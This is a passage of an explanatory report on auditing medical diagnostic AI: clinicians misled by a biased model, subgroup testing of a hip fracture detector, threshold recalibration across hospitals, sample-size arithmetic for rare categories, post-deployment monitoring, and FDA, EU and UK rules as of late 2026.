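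*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which gave a careful reader a clue that something was wrong.

Without a model, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed.

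| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the ordinary one. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or not at all.

A hospital could easily overlook such harm. If these effects carried over to a model that was biased for only 5% of patients, clinicians shown predictions without heatmaps would still become about 2 points more accurate on average (0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3), but about 11 points less accurate for that 5%. The study used written cases, and clinicians who can examine a patient or order another test might be less likely to accept a wrong prediction.

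In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health professionals raised the danger of wrong conclusions that appear certain. One surgeon pointed out that junior doctors often sound unsure when they make a mistake, which prompts a senior colleague to check. A model's confident output lacks that cue, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

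### Advice from language models

Referring patients according to a language model's stated confidence would have the same weakness, since GPT-6 Sol made most of its errors on MetaMedQA with high confidence.

Trials of physicians using language models have mostly measured average performance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from a small loss to a moderate gain. In another, 92 physicians planned treatment for five written cases. Those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

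A newer trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a larger benefit. After statistical adjustment, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 2.7 to 22.6 points.

An average gain in accuracy does not show how often physicians gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. If accuracy rises from 62 to 75 patients in 100, the assistant may have corrected 13 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 25 and caused 12. In the second case, the 12 new mistakes might all be in patients with the same unusual disease. Barone and colleagues therefore want future trials to count harmful changes of decision separately and to measure the time clinicians spend checking the advice.

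## Which checks outside the model can find the failures it does not report?

A hospital can find many of these failures by comparing the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each category of patient its doctors consider important. In one audit, a hip fracture detector that outperformed radiologists on average was wrong about three of the six patients with abnormal bones. These checks depend on information the model does not have, and they can miss failures in categories that nobody has thought of or that contain very few patients.

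### Establishing the true diagnosis

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested the hip fracture detector on 4,577 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital's emergency department, 640 of which showed a fracture. They established the true diagnoses by combining the X-ray reports with surgical records, later CT or MRI scans of 96 patients, and at least six months of follow-up. Surgery confirmed 91% of the fractures.

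This effort matters because up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture need imaging beyond the first X-ray, and about a third of those patients have a fracture. If the team had relied on the first report alone, they would have counted the model's answer as correct when both it and the radiologist missed a fracture.

Once a model is in use, it can also affect which diagnoses the hospital confirms. Suppose 100 patients have a fracture, and the model flags 90, who all get a scan. The other ten go home, and only three come back and are diagnosed. The hospital's records then show 93 fractures, of which the model flagged 90, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% instead of 90%.

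A check also needs a list of categories. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggest that radiologists' professional bodies write one for each diagnostic task. Such a list could grow indefinitely. One skin cancer study described more than 2,000 diagnostic categories but tested its model on only three broad classes. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon would therefore test only the categories that are both dangerous to miss and likely to cause a model trouble. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the list would include patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain.

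### Listing the ways a model could fail

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) turn these ideas into a five-stage procedure, adapted from a general method for auditing AI. They use the hip fracture detector as their main example.

The auditors first write down what the model is for and what it should achieve (scoping). The hip model looks for fractures on X-rays of emergency patients. A positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, more imaging. The hospital hopes for faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also define any outcome so serious that it should never happen.

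In the next stage, mapping, the auditors follow a patient's path through the clinic and list what could go wrong at each step. Engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis. The auditors score each possible failure and use the combined scores to decide which to investigate first. In the hip audit, severity scores ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency scores from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks the risks and does not measure how safe the model is.

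Such an analysis normally includes a third score for how likely staff are to notice the failure before it does harm. The hip auditors left this score out because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures in their ordinary work, so nearly all the failures would have scored the same.

The auditors then collect materials, including test images, earlier results and a description of the training data. They rarely need the training images or the program code. It is usually enough to run the model on new cases and see its answers, so a hospital can audit a commercial product if the manufacturer allows it. The test cases need labels beyond the diagnosis, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner.

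### Testing the listed categories

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited the hip model on 400 of the X-rays, half of them with a fracture. Five radiologists read the same images. A radiologist had defined the fracture categories beforehand, by location and by how far the broken pieces had moved apart. The table shows the AUROC for some of the groups.

| Category | X-rays | Model | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
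| All | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Cervical fractures | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The model did worse than the radiologists only on the subtle fractures, and there were just nine of those. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the model showed no obviously abnormal behaviour in the listed categories.

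That conclusion depends partly on the measure and the number of cases. In the larger hip fracture test described earlier, which probably used the same model, sensitivity was lower for cervical fractures than overall. AUROC can stay high in a category with lower sensitivity, so an audit should also report sensitivity and specificity for each category at the threshold the clinic will use.

### A category missing from the list

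After the tests of the listed categories, a radiologist looked at all ten of the model's errors, nine missed fractures and one false alarm. Patients with abnormal bones or joints seemed overrepresented among them. The team went back through the 400 X-rays and found six patients with a severely deformed hip joint or with Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal and can leave bones misshapen. The model was wrong about three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

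The overall figure hardly reflected the problem. Without these six patients, the error rate would have been 1.8% (7 of 394).

Three errors in six cases is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The radiologist also noticed the group by looking at the errors, so the pattern is more likely to be a coincidence than if someone had named the group beforehand. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this and present the audit as a way to discover possible weaknesses, which a larger test would have to confirm.

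They also found that the model missed a fracture whose pieces had clearly moved apart, an error that a person would be unlikely to make. Heatmaps suggested that the model relied mainly on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms a smooth curve with the pelvis in a healthy hip. In this patient, the broken pieces may have lined up into a similar curve, but a single case cannot establish this.

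Liu and colleagues also recommend testing the model on difficult or altered images. Auditing agents can now partly automate this. However, changing the brightness or blur of images would not have revealed the model's failure in cases of Paget's disease.

### Deciding what to do about a weakness

In the last stage of the audit, called reflection, the auditors decide how to respond. A developer can retrain the model with more cases from the weak category, move the threshold or change the instructions for use. A hospital that bought the model usually cannot alter it, but can have a clinician check certain patients, stop using the model for them or withdraw it altogether.

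For the hip model, the auditors recommended watching for false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones. If the false alarms proved systematic, the developers could exclude such patients from the model's intended use. They had already excluded hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hips in the hospital's collection, and their software detects the implants automatically.

Excluding patients works only if someone can identify them before the model reads their images. A radiographer may notice a badly deformed hip, but nobody can exclude patients for a disease that hasn't been diagnosed. Liu and colleagues worry that exclusions could create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care.

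### Setting the threshold again at a new hospital

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the hip model on 81 X-rays from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. The AUROC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the original threshold of 0.62 fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. They consider the model clinically unusable at Stanford with that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%.

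The table applies these results and those from the full set of 4,577 Adelaide X-rays to 1,000 hips, 14% of them fractured, as in Adelaide.

| Hospital and threshold | Fractures found | Fractures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 132 | 8 | 8 |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 105 | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford, 0.0001 | 136 | 4 | 105 |

The new threshold would find 31 more fractures but produce about 105 false alarms. That may be worthwhile in an emergency department, where a missed hip fracture can delay surgery, but the decision belongs to the hospital's doctors. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose and tested the threshold on the same 81 X-rays.

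Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, could offer no reasonable explanation for the fall in sensitivity. As with the oedema patients described earlier, a difference in how common the condition is cannot explain this, so something else must have lowered the scores at Stanford.

A hospital doesn't need to know the cause to set a new threshold, but it needs enough local patients with confirmed diagnoses. If a model finds 38 of 40 fractures, its sensitivity in the sample is 95%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. If it finds 380 of 400, the range narrows to about 92% to 97%. At a fracture rate of 14%, collecting 400 fractures takes nearly 2,900 X-rays. A threshold that suits the hospital's patients on average may still be wrong for one category of them.

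### How many cases to check

Suppose a hospital checks a random sample of the model's answers against confirmed diagnoses and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening with *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 300 cases, *p* is about 1%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate for its patients as a whole is below 1%. It can be much less confident about any one category, because the sample contains few patients from each.

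| Category's share of patients | Expected number among 300 | Error rate ruled out if none is wrong | Random cases needed to get 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | above 1% | 300 |
| 10% | 30 | above 10% | 3,000 |
| 2% | 6 | above 39% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 3 | above 63% | 30,000 |

A model can get 300 random cases right and still be wrong about one in three patients in a category that makes up 2% of all patients. To rule out an error rate above 1% in that category, the hospital needs to check 300 patients who belong to it. That takes about 15,000 cases if the hospital selects them at random, but only 300 if it can identify those patients beforehand.

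Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon both recommend that developers look for more cases of an important category if a test set has too few, instead of adding ten thousand cases at random.

How much work this saves depends on the hospital's records. If they note the make of the scanner, a database search will find the patients in seconds. If the category is "no chest drain", someone has to look at the images to find them. That is still quicker than establishing the true diagnosis for every patient, and easier for software to do.

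### Checking confident answers

The sample must include cases that the model classified with high confidence. In the referral example from the previous section, the model was wrong in 15% of the 2,000 cases that went to clinicians and 2.5% of the 8,000 that it decided alone. The 200 errors in those 8,000 cases were all in one category of 400 patients.

If the hospital checked the model only against the clinicians' decisions, a sample of 300 referred cases would contain about 45 errors, none of them from this category. A random sample of 300 of the cases the model decided would contain seven or eight errors, all from this category. Even if nobody had listed the category, a clinician who looked at those seven or eight patients together might well notice what they had in common, as the radiologist did with the abnormal hips.

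The hospital can sample the two groups separately and still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of cases. Here that is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. Without checking confident cases, the hospital would have had no direct evidence about the 400 patients for whom the model was most dangerous. These checks will usually seem wasteful, because most confident cases are right.

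### Monitoring a model in use

An audit tests a model at one moment, but scanners, patients and treatments change. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a "hard stop threshold", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the model. This avoids arguments about whether to stop after a problem has appeared.

Suppose a hospital confirms 20 hip fractures a month and decides to stop using the model if it misses four or more in a month. If the model's sensitivity is still 95%, the hospital will stop by mistake in fewer than 2% of months. If sensitivity has fallen to 75%, as it did at Stanford, the hospital has a 77% chance of stopping in the first month.

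Such a rule works for a large fall in performance that affects all patients. It would probably not have revealed the problem with abnormal bones, which raised the hip model's overall error rate by less than one percentage point. To find that problem, the hospital would have to count errors separately for patients with abnormal bones, and it might take years to collect enough of these patients.

Checking a model's accuracy over time also requires true diagnoses, which Liu and colleagues warn can be difficult or impossible to obtain in routine care. Without them, a hospital can still track the share of patients the model flags, or changes in the images. But these signals are hard to interpret, because a change in image features can set off an alarm without affecting any of the model's answers.

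The published cases in which outside checks caught a failure tend to involve models that flagged too many cases, which staff can see. The silent test of Google's mammography system in London revealed an excessive recall rate before the system affected any patient, and nurses at the University of Michigan noticed themselves that there were too many sepsis alerts.

Missed patients attract less attention. A radiologist who saw the Swiss mammography model's low scores one at a time would have had no reason to suspect the Philips machines. Researchers found the pattern by sorting the confirmed cancers by manufacturer.

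Disappointing results from diagnostic software can take years to emerge. American screening programmes widely adopted computer-aided detection software for mammograms in the 1990s and 2000s after promising early tests. According to Oakden-Rayner, it brought no clinical benefit in practice and may have done harm. One of the main studies cited for this was not published until 2015.

### Learning from incidents

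Incident reports can add categories missing from the original list. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that auditors look for clusters of errors that don't fit any existing category and report them, so that the professional body can add them to the shared list. For instance, if several hospitals reported missed fractures in patients with Paget's disease, every later test of a hip model could include such patients.

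Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses too. One hospital may avoid harm because a radiologist rereads every X-ray the next morning, but another hospital with the same model may not have that safeguard.

Reports cannot show how often a failure happens, because they do not count the patients for whom the model was right. Three reports about Paget's disease might mean three errors in six patients or three in 600. Such reports are a reason to collect more cases and measure the error rate. Reports also depend on someone noticing the mistake, and the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* warns that many errors can go undetected until they harm a patient.

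### What regulators ask for at the end of 2026

In the United States, the most detailed official advice on subgroup testing is still a draft. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers plan separate analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital, equipment and any other factor that might affect performance. It warns that good results in some groups can hide poor results in others. It also recommends that people who establish the true diagnoses not see the model's answers.

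The list is sensible, and testing by equipment would have revealed the problem with Philips mammograms. But the draft calls for enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A developer might consider nine subtle fractures reasonable, but a model that made no errors on those nine could still have an error rate as high as 28%.

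The draft says that poor performance in a subgroup can make a device unsafe for those patients, which may narrow the population the developer can market it to. Including results by subgroup in the labelling can also help users. The draft has a section on monitoring performance after sale and a sample "model card", a short summary of a model's purpose and results.

None of this binds developers, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. But the law requires reports to the agency when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. For a diagnostic model, such a report depends on someone connecting the patient's injury with a wrong answer that may have looked like any other answer.

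*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the FDA made finalising the draft one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. The agency has already finalised a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which explains how a developer can get approval in advance for planned changes to a model. This could make it easier to retrain a model or adjust its threshold after an audit.

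Rules for generative models, which include language models, are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. In October, officials from the FDA and the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, were still discussing how to build suitable frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

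In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to monitor all their devices after sale and to report serious incidents. The AI Act of 2024 also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. As adopted, the act applied this duty to medical devices only from August 2027. In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. These laws leave manufacturers to work out which disease subtypes or earlier treatments matter for a particular model.

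### Rare diseases, late outcomes and cost

Even after a rare category has been named, finding enough patients who belong to it can take years. If 1.5% of hip patients have abnormal bones, as in the audit, finding 300 of them would take about 20,000 X-rays. The Royal Adelaide Hospital collected 50,363 suitable X-rays in 11 years, so a large hospital would need more than four years to collect that many. For rarer conditions, hospitals would have to pool their cases, and the results might then depend on differences between the hospitals.

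Some outcomes also arrive late. The hip team waited at least six months for each patient's outcome, and cancers that everyone missed at screening may not appear until a year or two later. By then, the manufacturer may have replaced the model.

A list can't include a disease that has not yet appeared, and it may lack information the hospital never recorded. For example, the hip team had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so they could not test whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

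Deciding how well a model must perform is also difficult, because hospitals seldom measure how often their own doctors are wrong about a particular category. Liu and colleagues name British screening for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease as exceptions. Without those figures, a hospital cannot tell whether a model with a 10% error rate in some category should be withdrawn or used more.

These checks take time from people who understand both the disease and the software. Liu and colleagues note that medical schools do not teach these skills together, and cite concerns in Britain and Australia that suitably trained clinicians are rare. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has recommended that every imaging practice appoint a radiologist to audit its models regularly. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that labelling, subgroup testing and audits are slow, but wrote in 2021 that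 no other reliable methods were available. Software for finding categories where a model performs poorly has improved since then, but someone still has to confirm the diagnoses that the software relies on.
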